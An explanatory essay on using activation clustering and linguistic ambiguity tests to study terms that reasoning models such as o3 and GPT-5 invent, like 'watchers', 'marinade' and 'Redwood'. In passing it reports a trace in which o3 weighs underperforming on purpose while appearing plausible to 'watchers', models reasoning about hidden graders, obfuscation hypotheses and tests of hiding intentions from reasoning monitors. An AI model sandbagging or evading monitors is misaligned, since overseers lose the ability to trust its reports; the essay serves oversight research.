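# Clustering a language model's activations to find the senses of a term it invented

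## Word senses, hidden states and terms a model makes up

Word-sense induction groups the occurrences of a word by meaning, without a list of senses given in advance. An occurrence is one appearance of the word in a text, together with its context. The senses come from the texts themselves, so the method needs neither dictionaries nor hand-labelled text, as Ustalov, Panchenko and colleagues (2019) explain in *Watset*. Researchers have applied word-sense induction to ordinary words such as *suit* and *space* since the 1990s.

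Clustering can also be used for words that a language model has made up, by grouping the vectors that the model computes at each occurrence. Such words appear in reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. People who read the traces to check on a model need to know whether a strange word has several tight senses, with few cases in between, or one diffuse sense that varies continuously.

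### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces. A common word is often a single token, while a newly coined one is usually split into several. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a column of 12 to 96 or more blocks above each token (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Transformers*). Each block adds to the vector it receives from the block below. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state or an activation.

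What a block adds depends largely on attention, the operation that brings information from other tokens into a token's vector. In Jurafsky and Martin's simplified version, the output for token $i$ is a weighted sum

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ from the layer below, and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ grows with the similarity between $x_i$ and $x_j$. (The real operation first multiplies the vectors by learned matrices and runs many such sums in parallel.) If *pond* and *trees* come before *bank*, some of their content ends up in the vector for *bank*. This is why the same word gets a different vector in each context. Older systems such as word2vec had one vector per word, so the river bank and the savings bank shared it.

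The condition $j \le i$ makes the model causal, meaning that each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. In Jurafsky and Martin's sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", *it* refers to the chicken. If the last word is changed to "wide", *it* refers to the road. A causal model gives *it* the same hidden state in both sentences, at every layer, because they differ only after that word. BERT, which is used in much of the research on word senses, is bidirectional and takes in the text on both sides of a word, so its vectors for *it* can differ between the two sentences. But the models that write reasoning traces are generally causal. If a trace introduces a term and explains it only in the next clause, the hidden state at the term's first appearance doesn't include the explanation.

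*Masked Language Models*, a 2026 draft chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, reproduces a plot by Coenen and colleagues (2019) of BERT vectors for *die* in many sentences. The singular of *dice*, the English verb and the German article form separate clouds. Within one cloud, the points are also roughly ordered by the number of people who die. Coenen and colleagues also tested a simple classifier that gave each test word the labelled sense whose average vector was nearest. It scored 71.1 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100, and beat the best earlier system. So the vectors do carry sense, but the plot shows gradual variation as well as gaps, and according to the chapter, such vectors can be clustered without dividing into fully discrete senses. The philosopher Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, argues that the way the transformer works yields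 a whole theory of how context affects meaning.

### Invented terms, and why not just ask

A model-invented term is a string that a model coined, or an ordinary word that it uses repeatedly in a way standard usage does not explain. Coined strings are fairly easy to search for, but ordinary words with new meanings are harder to find. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) needed extensive manual review to spot terms like "watchers", which a model increasingly used for whatever might be overseeing it. The definition includes repetition because a single odd use may be a slip, and one use cannot be grouped with others anyway.

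Some of these terms may have no meaning to find. *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two possible explanations for the odd wording in traces. The wording could be like private shorthand that evolved over time, or it could have simply drifted because nothing in training rewarded a humanlike style. A patient reader could recover the meanings of shorthand, but drift might leave some words without any.

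Asking the model to define the term is useful, but the model writes its definition in a new context, and a good guess from the word's spelling and surroundings would look just like a true report of what the term meant when the model used it.

Some evidence also suggests that models fail to report what training has taught them. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained on loan applications, with rewards that followed a simple bias such as approving every Canadian. The model learned to decide entirely on nationality or gender but rarely mentioned either in its reasoning. The researchers describe the work as incomplete, and it is only indirectly relevant here because a reason for a decision is not the meaning of a word. More directly, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the meaning of the same term changed during training, so a finished model's definition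 may not fit a trace that an earlier version wrote. It seems best to treat the model's definition as a hypothesis and check it against how the model uses the word.

### From word counts to hidden states

*Automatic Word Sense Discrimination* (Schütze, 1998) laid the foundations for finding a word's senses by clustering its occurrences. Schütze counted how often words appear within a 50-word window of one another in 17 months of New York Times text. Each word's counts form its vector, and words from similar topics have similar vectors. To represent one occurrence of an ambiguous word, he added up the vectors of the words around it, giving more weight to words that appear in few documents. An occurrence of *suit* near *law*, *judge* and *statute* thus gets a vector that points towards legal vocabulary. He then clustered these context vectors into a preset number of groups and used each group's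 average, its centroid, to represent a sense. A new occurrence goes to the sense with the nearest centroid.

He tried this on 20 words, ten of which he had made by merging two unrelated phrases, so that he could check the right answer in the original text. The best version with two clusters sorted about 90% of occurrences correctly, while assigning every occurrence to its word's most common sense would have scored about 61% on average. The conditions were favourable, because each word had two main senses and between about 1,000 and 21,000 training occurrences. The method also struggled where a sense has no topic of its own. On the artificial word made from *wide range* and *consulting firm*, the different versions averaged 66%, barely above the 62% for always choosing the more common phrase, because *wide range* can come up in text about almost anything.

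Twenty years later, Kutuzov (2018), in *Russian Word Sense Induction by Clustering Averaged Word Embeddings*, used much the same method with ready-made word vectors instead of counts. He scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human grouping and about 0 for chance. The system scored 0.71 on words with unrelated meanings, such as a Russian word for both "pine wood" and "boron". It scored 0.24 and 0.21 on two sets mostly of words with related meanings, and no competing team scored above 0.34 on either. This difference matters here because the uses of a term that one model made up are more likely to be related than to be accidental homonyms.

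A hidden state serves the same purpose as Schütze's context vector and can hold more information, because adding up word vectors discards word order. Schütze noted that *interest in* indicates attention and *interest on* indicates a charge for borrowed money, a clue that his topic vectors missed. BERT's vector for *interest* can reflect the preposition, but a causal model's can't, because the preposition comes after the word.

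Clustering contextual vectors is now a standard way to find word senses, but the problem is far from solved. In *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2025) tested such methods on text with natural word frequencies. No unsupervised method beat the one-cluster baseline, which puts all occurrences of a word in a single group. They also asked three language models from 2024 to sort the sentences directly, and these mostly did even worse, though newer models may well do better.

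### The procedure in outline

For a model-invented term the steps are these:

1. Collect the occurrences, each with the full text before it, including the prompt. A sentence cut out of its trace gives a different hidden state from the one the model computed in the original run.
2. Run the model over each text. One pass yields the hidden state of every token at every layer. Ideally this is the same version of the model that wrote the text, which outsiders can manage only if its weights are public. A different model's vectors show how that other model processes the word.
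3. Extract one vector per occurrence, from a chosen layer and a chosen token.
4. Correct the space, so that distances between vectors are informative.
5. Test whether the vectors form groups at all. Many clustering algorithms, if asked for three groups, will return three even from a featureless cloud.
6. Cluster the vectors, if there is something to cluster.
7. Read samples from each cluster and write down what its members have in common, if anything.

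The correction is necessary because raw hidden states mostly point in the same direction, a property called anisotropy. According to *Masked Language Models*, the cosine between the final-layer vectors of two randomly chosen words can be close to 1, the value for identical directions. One cause is a handful of "rogue" dimensions with very large values, which swamp the rest. The usual remedy is to standardise each dimension,

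$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

with the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ taken over a large collection of vectors. For a term with thirty occurrences, a wide sample of other text is probably a better source for these two figures than the thirty vectors themselves.

*Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline close to this outline. The toolkit takes a word that recurs across subjects, such as *current* in physics, finance and geography, and measures at each layer how far the subjects' vectors separate. At the bottom of the stack, every occurrence of a word has the same vector, apart from the effect of position, so any separation higher up must come from context. This holds only if the tokens are also the same. Some tokenizers encode a word differently at the start of a text and in the middle,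 and an analyst who overlooks this could get two clusters that reflect only a space character. The manual reports no results, so it gives no evidence that the method works. The toolkit also starts from known groups, using each article's Wikipedia category as a stand-in for the word's sense, and no such groups exist for an invented term.

Marques and colleagues keep only the first occurrence of the word in each document, to stop one long document from dominating. This is reasonable because a word tends to keep one sense throughout a discourse, so forty occurrences in a single trace provide much less evidence than forty separate observations. For an invented term, however, the rule shrinks a sample that may already be small, and in a causal model it keeps the occurrences with the least text before them. A compromise would be to take a few occurrences from each trace and record which trace each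 came from, to check later whether the clusters simply group occurrences by trace.

### What an invented term lacks

Research on ordinary words relies on dictionaries and labelled occurrences. An invented term has neither, so there are no reference senses to score a clustering against. The samples are often small too. An invented term may have a few dozen occurrences in all, while one of the standard English test sets that Mosolova and colleagues review has exactly 100 for most of its words.

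Thousands of people use an ordinary word independently, and their agreement is part of the evidence that it has a given sense. An invented term lacks this evidence because one model wrote every occurrence, and usually the same model supplies the vectors. The model's habits of phrasing run through the whole sample, so a cluster may reflect a habit instead of a meaning. If the sample mixes traces from several stages of training, it is not quite the work of one author, but a cluster may then reflect only a training stage.

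### Sense and referent

If the occurrences form one compact cluster that persists when the analyst changes the settings, that is evidence of consistent use. It does not show what the word stands for, which philosophers call its referent. *Unicorn* has a steady sense but no referent, and *the president* keeps its sense while its referent changes every few years. A model might likewise use "scoreboard" with one consistent sense for a real grading program, for a different grader in each task, or for a grader that does not exist. The vectors could look much alike in all three cases.

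Clustering does not name the senses it finds. Schütze split the work into discrimination, which groups occurrences that share a meaning, and labelling, which assigns a sense to each group. His method does only discrimination. Kutuzov calls induced senses nameless and often hard to interpret directly. A person has to read samples to name a sense. Identifying what the term refers to usually requires evidence from outside the text, such as whether the task had a grader and whether the model still uses the term when an experimenter removes the grader.

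The difference can change how readers judge a trace. The evaluation group METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes credited other people's tests to the organisation Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. If so, what looks like a factual error may not be a mistake about who wrote the test.

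## Reports of recurring invented terms in reasoning models

Most published examples of model-invented terms come from OpenAI's reasoning models, chiefly o3 and GPT-5. OpenAI trained both with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes what it did in successful attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the result, nothing in this process requires the model to use words with their ordinary meanings in its reasoning trace.

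### Words that changed during training

The most detailed record covers part of o3's training before its safety training. For their post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, on five test scenarios. One scenario gives the model an impossible coding task, and another pressures it to falsify a log. They tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", and recorded how often each referred to something outside the scenario's story, such as a hidden grader. Early checkpoints rarely used these words, but later ones used them more often, and a larger share of those uses referred to something outside the story.

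The growing share matters more than the growing frequency. A model may write "scoreboard" more often because it talks more about scores, but a shift in what the word refers to means the model has put it to a new use. An analyst who pooled all the checkpoints might find two groups of occurrences, one for scoreboards in the story and one for the imagined grader. Even so, the word may have kept one broad sense, "whatever keeps the score", and gained only a new referent.

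The blog post *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a trace in which o3 considers doing badly on purpose. The model writes that "we also want to appear plausible to watchers", who might run tests. 1a3orn takes the watchers to be humans who may be reading the trace. One commenter thought the word was religious language, as if for supernatural beings that monitor thoughts, and another replied that the plain reading was enough. So people can disagree about a term's sense even when they roughly agree on what it refers to.

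Several words can also share one meaning. In one trace from the OpenAI post, the model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. Clustering the occurrences of "score" alone would not reveal this. The analyst would have to cluster the occurrences of all three words together and check whether the same clusters contain different words.

"Redwood" is the best candidate for a diffuse sense. Across the five scenarios, the model wrote it even more often than "OpenAI". Most uses related to deception, evaluation or alignment, but a few occurred near names like "PharmaQualityBot" and "Mine Safety", mostly when the model was recalling "similar tasks" that it may have made up. One broad meaning, "to do with AI safety tests", would explain most of these uses, but so would three narrow meanings that share a topic, such as the organisation, a dataset that the model attributes to it,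 and a style of test. Describing how the uses vary doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Finding terms by counting words

To find odd words without reading every trace, researchers can compare how often a word appears in traces with how often it appears in ordinary text:

$$r(w) = \frac{f_{\text{traces}}(w)}{f_{\text{web}}(w)}$$

Here $f$ is the word's share of all the words in each collection. A word the model uses normally should have a ratio near 1, and the analyst looks at words with extreme ratios. Schoen and Nitishinskaya used this method with a frequency list for general web text published in 2017. It picks out words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow".

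1a3orn reports that "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's traces on science puzzles as in normal human text. At that ratio, a word that appeared once in every ten million words of web text would appear about once in every 1,200 words of the traces.

"Watchers" and "scoreboard" are much harder to catch by word frequency, which is why Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to find such terms by reading. They are ordinary words in grammatical sentences, but they refer to something unusual, which a word count doesn't measure. A model working on tests and code will also use "evaluation" and "function" far more often than they appear in web text, so "scoreboard" would be one of hundreds of words with a moderately raised ratio, most of them unremarkable. Words that became common after the frequency list was compiled will also have high ratios, even when the model uses them normally.

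Traces from an earlier checkpoint on the same tasks would probably be a better baseline, because the topics would match. We could then find words that the later checkpoint uses more often, but not words that changed meaning while their frequency stayed the same, so reading some of the traces seems unavoidable.

### The "marinade" case

METR found many mentions of "marinade" in GPT-5's traces but could not determine what the word meant. In the extract it published, GPT-5 is writing a program that prompts a weaker model to solve coding problems. The trace includes a reminder to stay within the time limit, then one to also "ensure marinade", followed by a note about calling the model gpt-3.5-turbo. The word is used like a noun for something desirable, which narrows its meaning very little.

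A forum user then showed GPT-5 the passage in a separate session, told it that it often used the word, and asked what the word meant. GPT-5 answered that "marinade" was its shorthand for a hard requirement, something that must be baked into the solution, and that the requirement in this passage was to call gpt-3.5-turbo. It added that it sometimes used the word for soaking a model in context.

The answer is plausible, but it is weak evidence, because the question contained the passage and GPT-5 could have guessed the meaning from it. The question also presupposed that the word had a meaning, which encouraged GPT-5 to supply one. When another user repeated the experiment several times, the answers varied widely, from "must keep" to "let this soak in", whereas a model reporting a fixed private meaning should be more consistent.

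A model's failure to explain the words is also hard to interpret. An experimenter asked o3 to work out the meaning of a string of odd words that recur in its own reasoning, including "marinade", "illusions" and "vantage". It tried letter counts, ciphers and the initials of synonyms, then repeated the string, 14 times in one stretch, and did not identify them as words it often used. This doesn't establish that the words mean nothing to o3, because o3 writes its reasoning in a separate channel from its conversation with the user and may treat a word differently when it appears in a question. Researchers who train a new word into a model can compare the model's definition with a known meaning, but there is no known meaning for o3's use of "marinade".

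Other forum users suggested better tests. One is to ask only what the word means in the sentence, without hints. Another is to give the model the trace up to "ensure marinade, meaning" and sample many continuations. This puts the model in nearly the same context as the original use, though a continuation could still be a guess. The definition would be more trustworthy if most of the continuations agreed and also fitted passages the model had not seen.

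### Shorthand or residue

People who have read many of these traces disagree about whether the odd words carry meaning. 1a3orn lists six possible causes, which can act together, and gives one or two predictions for each.

| Possible cause | What the odd words do | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| New, better language | Carry meaning more efficiently than English | Removing them does a lot of harm to performance |
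| Spandrels | Nothing; they happened to accompany good reasoning | Removing them does little or no harm |
| Context refresh | Fill space, which breaks up a repetitive train of thought | They come in long runs, and removing them does some harm |
| Deliberate obfuscation | Hide the reasoning from human readers | They are commoner where people are likely to check |
| Natural drift | Carry meaning no better than English does | Penalising them costs nothing in performance |
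| Conflicting habits | Nothing; two learned routines interfere | They appear on unusual questions and do not grow much over training |

In biology, a spandrel is a by-product of evolution that natural selection did not favour for its own sake. Training can produce an equivalent if a model reasons well, happens to repeat a word, and then gets the answer right, because the reward reinforces everything in that attempt, including the repetition. Schoen, commenting on 1a3orn's post, pointed to a Meta report on a code-writing model in which this seems to have happened. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early on, but it could increase later if some successful attempts contained it.

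The causes matter for clustering because spandrels and filler have no senses to find. Any clusters in their activations would reflect something else, such as position in a loop.

Obfuscation fits the evidence poorly. If o3 used "marinade" to hide its reasoning, the term's ratio should be higher on the alignment puzzles, where a human check is more likely, but it was 6,943 there and higher on the science puzzles. Drift alone is probably an incomplete explanation, because DeepSeek reported a slight loss of performance when it rewarded its R1 model for keeping to one language. That reward targeted language mixing, though, so the result is weak evidence about English words with new meanings.

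The main evidence that these words are residue is that o3 sometimes repeats "illusions", "vantage" and "disclaim" ten or more times in a row, and the later repetitions don't seem to add anything. In one such trace, the model interrupts the repetition with "Ok I'm going insane" and then reasons normally again. Proponents of this view also argue that the vocabulary cannot be necessary, because models from other developers perform as well or better while writing in something much closer to ordinary English.

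Those who see drifting shorthand reply that the loops are a separate phenomenon. Before o3's safety training, long repeated strings were far rarer than they were afterward, but "watchers" and "scoreboard" had already taken on new uses. They also question the comparison with other developers, who may have trained their models' traces to be readable, on purpose or by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function while training several Claude models. The readability of those traces is therefore not good evidence of what happens without such pressure.

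Sceptics reply that if hidden training can explain every readable model, no readable model could count against the drift view. Pressure on the traces also doesn't reliably make them readable, since OpenAI's safety training worked directly on o3's traces and seems to have made them less readable.

Jozdien, a researcher who was finishing a paper on illegible reasoning, takes an intermediate position in a comment on 1a3orn's post. On this view, the odd tokens are not part of the reasoning but may still help, perhaps because each extra token gives the model another round of computation. Jozdien also points out that the removal test could lower performance simply because the model is not used to traces without the odd words. Removing an equal number of ordinary words for comparison might roughly separate the two effects.

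The loops are probably residue, but other uses of the same words may not be. In one trace, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, wrote about reusing known solutions and said that some may be invalid because of "code illusions". METR, which published the extract, reads this as a remark about potentially invalid solutions, so "illusions" seems to have a meaning here. An analyst should therefore set the loops aside before clustering such a word, because thirty copies of "illusions" in near-identical contexts would form a compact cluster that reflected the repetition rather than a sense of the word.

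The meaning of "Myself" is less settled, and the term is a good candidate for a clustering study. o3 often writes "Myself", capitalized, where English would use "I". Some readers believe it names the voice that writes the reasoning, as distinct from "ChatGPT", which answers the user. Others find it interchangeable with "I" and "we". If the first reading is right, the hidden states for "Myself" should separate from those for "I" in similar sentences, even after the analyst controls for spelling.

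### Later models

Odd wording has continued in newer models, although there is little published evidence. METR examined 81 traces from two checkpoints of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and found several instances of what it calls non-standard language. It found limited evidence that such language was less common than in GPT-5, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. The later GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 0.55% of its reasoning tokens in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Many of these tokens were sensible foreign substitutes for English words rather than invented terms.

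The clearest report from outside OpenAI is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June 2026. Anthropic ran an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts and found that, in a few environments, long traces drifted into invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. The model usually returned to a more normal style just before it used a tool or replied to a person. The most extreme traces come from a card puzzle, where the model starts in understandable language and gradually becomes harder to follow.

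Some of the card jargon can be worked out. "Celled" seems to mean that a card has gone to a free cell, because the trace also writes such moves with an arrow and the word "cell". A card's "seat" seems to be the card it can rest on. An analyst could check both guesses against the layout and rules of the game, which provide outside evidence that "marinade" lacks. It is less clear that these words count as recurring terms, because each trace may build up its own jargon. The analyst would need to establish that "seat" means the same thing in different traces before pooling them.

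Despite its denser wording, Mythos 5 was generally weaker than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, on tests of hiding its intentions from a monitor that reads its reasoning. This fits the view that the jargon is a side effect of long problems. Newer models may need separate tests, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September, ranks that model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains.

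### Text without hidden states

The programmer Armin Ronacher noted in August 2026 that developers of closed models usually hide the reasoning traces, while those of open-weight models are visible. The closed-model extracts that outsiders can read have often been selected, so they can show that a usage exists but not how common it is. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before publication. According to METR's Lucas Sato, the redactions from its earlier GPT-5 report included some longer trace extracts, though none of the redactions affected the conclusions. Anthropic presents its card-puzzle passage as an extreme example.

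With a complete set of traces, an analyst could count a term, track its growth and compare its contexts. But the text alone would not show whether the model represents the watchers in one trace and the scoreboard in another as the same thing, or whether it distinguishes two senses of "Redwood" that look alike in the text. Vectors from a different, open model would not answer either question. No published study appears to have clustered the activations of a term that a model invented in its reasoning.

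Part of the obstacle is that the best-documented invented terms come from closed models, while traces from open models such as DeepSeek V3.2 mostly look like hurried human notes. For instance, DeepSeek V3.2 shortens "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. This suggests the model is imitating people who abbreviate rather than using a language invented to save tokens.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss may be a better place to look. Ronacher remarks that its reasoning text "sounds really funny", and anyone who runs it can record its hidden states. In the scenario where "Redwood" was most common, it appeared about 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens. If gpt-oss has an invented term that appears at that rate, a hundred occurrences would take nearly 300,000 tokens of reasoning, which is practical to generate with an open model.

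## What linguistics says separates several senses from one vague sense

Linguists have long disagreed about when a word has several meanings and when it has one meaning that covers many cases. *Word Sense Clustering and Clusterability* (McCarthy, Apidianaki and Erk, 2016) follows the linguist David Tuggy (1993) in placing words on a range from ambiguity to vagueness. *Crane* is ambiguous because it means either a bird or a lifting machine. *Thing* is vague because it has almost no meaning without context. *Aunt* is also vague because it covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister, and a listener can understand the word without knowing which one is meant.

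Polysemy, in which one word has several related meanings, lies in between. People paint pictures and they paint rooms, and painting a mural on a house is a bit like both. Another of Tuggy's examples is *break*, which people use for sticks, laws, horses, codes and records. He stressed that the boundaries between the three categories are blurred. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, also finds polysemy hard to define precisely, though it clearly differs from homonymy, where unrelated meanings happen to share a form.

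Philosophers mostly reserve "vague" for terms with borderline cases, such as *bald*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) therefore calls *aunt* "sense-general", and warns that people easily mistake a general sense for an ambiguity when the things it covers fall into distinct groups. Someone who orders filet mignon expects it cooked in a restaurant and raw at a butcher's, but the phrase means the same in both places. In a mixture of restaurant reviews and butchers' advertisements, the hidden states for *filet mignon* would probably form two clusters, so a gap between clusters does not establish that a word has two senses.

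### Tests for ambiguity

The classic source on linguists' tests for such cases is Zwicky and Sadock's *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*. One of the more successful tests checks whether a single use of a word can have two readings at once. Kilgarriff (1997), in *I don't believe in word senses*, illustrates it with "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes". Both women may have brought a fish, or both a medieval weapon, but the sentence can't mean that one brought a fish and the other a weapon. "So did" carries over the sense from the first half, so *pike* must have two senses. In "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick", one man may have raised his left hand and the other his right, so *hand* has one sense that doesn't specify left or right. A variant of the test applies one word to two subjects, as in "The colours and the feathers are light", which sounds like a joke because *light* has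 to mean "not dark" and "not heavy" at once.

By another test, from the philosopher Quine, a word has several senses if it can be both true and false of the same thing. "That bank isn't a bank" is awkward but could be true of a riverside, whereas "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is a contradiction. By a third test, which goes back to Aristotle, a word has one sense if a single definition covers all its uses and distinguishes it from other words. "Brother of someone who has a child" covers all uncles, so *uncle* has one sense. "Thing" covers both a harbour and a fortified wine, but it doesn't distinguish *port* from other words, so it doesn't show that *port* has one sense.

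The tests agree on easy words but often conflict on hard ones. Geeraerts (1993), in *Vagueness's puzzles, polysemy's vagaries*, argued that the distinction between polysemy and vagueness is unstable, and his later chapter *Sense individuation* collects many of the hard cases. For example, *dog* can mean any dog or only a male one. "Lady is a dog, but not a dog" makes sense if Lady is female, so the word has two senses by Quine's test. It has only one by Aristotle's test, because the general definition already covers male dogs.

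The same test can also give different results when the wording or context changes. "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" is odd, which suggests that *dissertation* has separate senses for the contents and the paper. But the oddness disappears in "Judy's dissertation is still thought provoking though yellowed with age". "John hit the wall and so did Fred" seems wrong if John did it by accident and Fred on purpose, but not if we know that Fred was imitating John.

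The linguist Alan Cruse described a case in which the meaning of *like* changes by small steps. "John likes blondes and racehorses" sounds normal, as does "John likes racehorses and fast cars". The series continues through clothes, aftershave and vintage port to marshmallows. Every neighbouring pair is acceptable, but "John likes blondes and marshmallows" is not. Cruse concluded that it makes no sense to ask how many senses *like* has. This is probably the clearest description in the linguistic literature of a diffuse sense, in which uses at the two ends differ a lot but there is no point between them where one meaning stops and another starts.

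Kilgarriff objects that linguists demonstrate the tests on words whose status nobody doubts, when the tests should settle the doubtful ones. For example, people are unsure whether "Ellen bought some beans and so did Harry" can mean that she bought plants and he bought food, so the test doesn't settle whether "beans" has two senses. The test also needs a sentence in which both uses are grammatical, so it can't compare "John ate the apple" with "John ate". And people judge a sentence odd only after interpreting all of it, so they can't tell whether the word or the situation makes it odd. Kilgarriff found no careful study of whether different people give the same verdicts, and preliminary work suggested that they often don't.

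Dunbar (2001), in *Towards a cognitive analysis of polysemy, ambiguity, and vagueness*, defends the distinction, arguing that the mind may separate ambiguity from vagueness even if the tests for it are weak. That seems right, but it doesn't help anyone classify a word. The dispute continues over polysemy in particular, where a word has several related senses. Moldovan reports that Viebahn argued in 2018 that tests such as joining two subjects to one word are unreliable in these cases. That is a problem for invented terms because their uses are likely to be related.

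### Senses as groups of occurrences

Kilgarriff's alternative starts from how dictionary writers work. They look up every occurrence of a word in a large collection of texts, each with a line of context. They sort the lines into groups that have much in common internally and little with the rest, then work out what unites each group before writing a definition. On this account, the occurrences are the basic facts and a sense is an abstraction from a group of them. A word is ambiguous if its uses fall into entirely distinct clusters, and is better described as vague if the clusters are less distinct. Kilgarriff expects no sharp line between the two.

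A lexicographer follows nearly the same steps as someone clustering hidden states, except that the lexicographer decides which lines of text are alike. Kilgarriff calls clustering a metaphor that treats these lines as points in space, and says that it needs an account of what makes two lines close. Distance between hidden states is one possible account, but it may not match the lexicographer's judgment.

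Kilgarriff also argues that the groups depend on a purpose, and that word senses do not exist without some reason to consider certain distinctions worth making. Purpose also matters for invented terms. Someone investigating whether a model behaves better when it thinks people are reading needs to know whether "watchers" are people or a grading program, but someone who only wants to know whether the model suspects a test can put the two together.

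The senses an analyst finds also depend on the choice of texts. About 97% of the 715 occurrences of *handbag* in the British National Corpus, a broad collection of British English, fit the word's ordinary sense. The rest include references to handbags as weapons, often Margaret Thatcher's, and to a style of dance music from around 1990. The musical use would be prominent in a collection of music journalism. An analyst who collects traces only from coding tasks might likewise miss a use that is common in safety tests.

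Even when a word has two opposed meanings, some of its uses don't belong to just one of them. *Sanction* usually means either punishment or approval, but the linguist Göran Kjellmer found sentences, such as one listing "vindication, enforcement, sanction" among the functions of religion, where it seems to mean control in general. Such cases are rare and don't make *sanction* a vague word. An analyst should therefore expect some stray points between clusters even when a term has well-defined senses.

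One objection to Kilgarriff is that some distinctions hold up whatever the purpose. He accepts this for *pike*, since almost anyone with a reason to read about a pike also has a reason to care whether it is a fish or a weapon. Experiments on word recognition also support the objection. People recognise *nurse* faster if they have just heard *doctor*. After *bank* on its own, they are faster with both *river* and *money*, but if the context fits only one meaning, the advantage for the other disappears within about a fifth of a second. Related meanings are less independent. The psychologist John Williams found that after *firm* in a context where it meant "strict", people were still faster with *solid*, but when it meant "solid", they were no faster with *strict*.

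Dictionary-style labelling can also be consistent across people. In the OntoNotes project, annotators agreed about 90% of the time, partly because the project kept regrouping a word's occurrences when annotators confused its senses. McCarthy and colleagues note that for some words, several rounds of regrouping still did not produce senses that annotators could separate reliably. These failures may be more informative than the agreement rate, because if the same procedure succeeds with one word and repeatedly fails with another, the words themselves probably differ.

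### Rating pairs of uses

Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2009) studied this difference by asking annotators to compare uses of a word instead of choosing a sense for each. Annotators read two sentences containing the same word and rated how similar its meaning was in the two, from 1 (completely different) through 3 (similar) to 5 (identical). McCarthy and colleagues later used a part of the data that has ten sentences for each of 45 words, which makes 45 possible pairs per word. The sentences for *post* include ones about fence posts, a job and the mail.

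The annotators gave mostly extreme ratings for some words, as one would expect for *crane*, and often chose the middle of the scale for others. Using broader senses did not remove this difference, though it might have if the second kind of word simply had many fine shades of meaning. In 2013 the same three researchers compared the ratings with shorter lists of broader senses. Uses within one broad sense were more alike than uses from different senses for some words, but the reverse was true for others.

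Jurgens and Klapaftis (2013) let annotators assign several senses to one occurrence, each with its own strength. Agreement still varied by word, from 0 to 0.903 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. McCarthy and colleagues conclude that some words need a graded description and others don't, and they look for numerical measures to distinguish the two kinds.

An average rating of 3 can mean that all the annotators chose 3 and agree that the uses are partly alike, or that half chose 1 and half chose 5 because they disagree about what one of the sentences means. The individual ratings are worth keeping to distinguish these cases.

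### Which tests work for a model's own term

Most of the classic tests depend on a fluent speaker's sense of what sounds odd, and nobody has that sense for o3's use of "watchers". Human readers would judge a test sentence by ordinary English, and the model might do the same. Asking the model to define the term has another weakness, which Geeraerts identifies in human introspection. People who introspect about the meaning of *clown* tend to imagine situations in which they would use the word and then look for what these have in common. This gives only indirect evidence about usage, which we can study directly in the available traces.

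An analyst can, however, search the traces for sentences in which the model has already combined two readings. If a trace used "watchers" once for a human reader and a grading program together, that would be some evidence of a single broad sense. It wouldn't be conclusive, because a pun can also combine two separate senses, though puns are presumably rarer in reasoning about code. Geeraerts discusses a 2013 cover of *The Economist* that showed the politicians Silvio Berlusconi and Beppe Grillo under the words "Send in the clowns". The plural covered both men, although Grillo had been a comedian and Berlusconi was a clown only figuratively.

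Aristotle's test is easier to apply because it doesn't need a fluent speaker. The analyst can write a definition from half the traces and check it on the other half. The definition should also exclude uses of words with other meanings. "Whatever keeps the score" might fit every use of "scoreboard", but if it fits the model's uses of "grade" and "reward" equally well, either the definition is too broad or the model uses the three words as synonyms.

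Translation is a less promising test. An ambiguous word should have separate translations in other languages, as the two meanings of *bat* usually do, but separate translations don't prove ambiguity. Croatian has different words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, yet *uncle* isn't ambiguous in English. *A Bayesian interpretation of cross-linguistic ambiguity tests* describes how to use such comparisons as evidence that makes ambiguity more or less probable. There are no bilingual speakers to consult about an invented term, and a model asked to translate a trace could translate the term literally.

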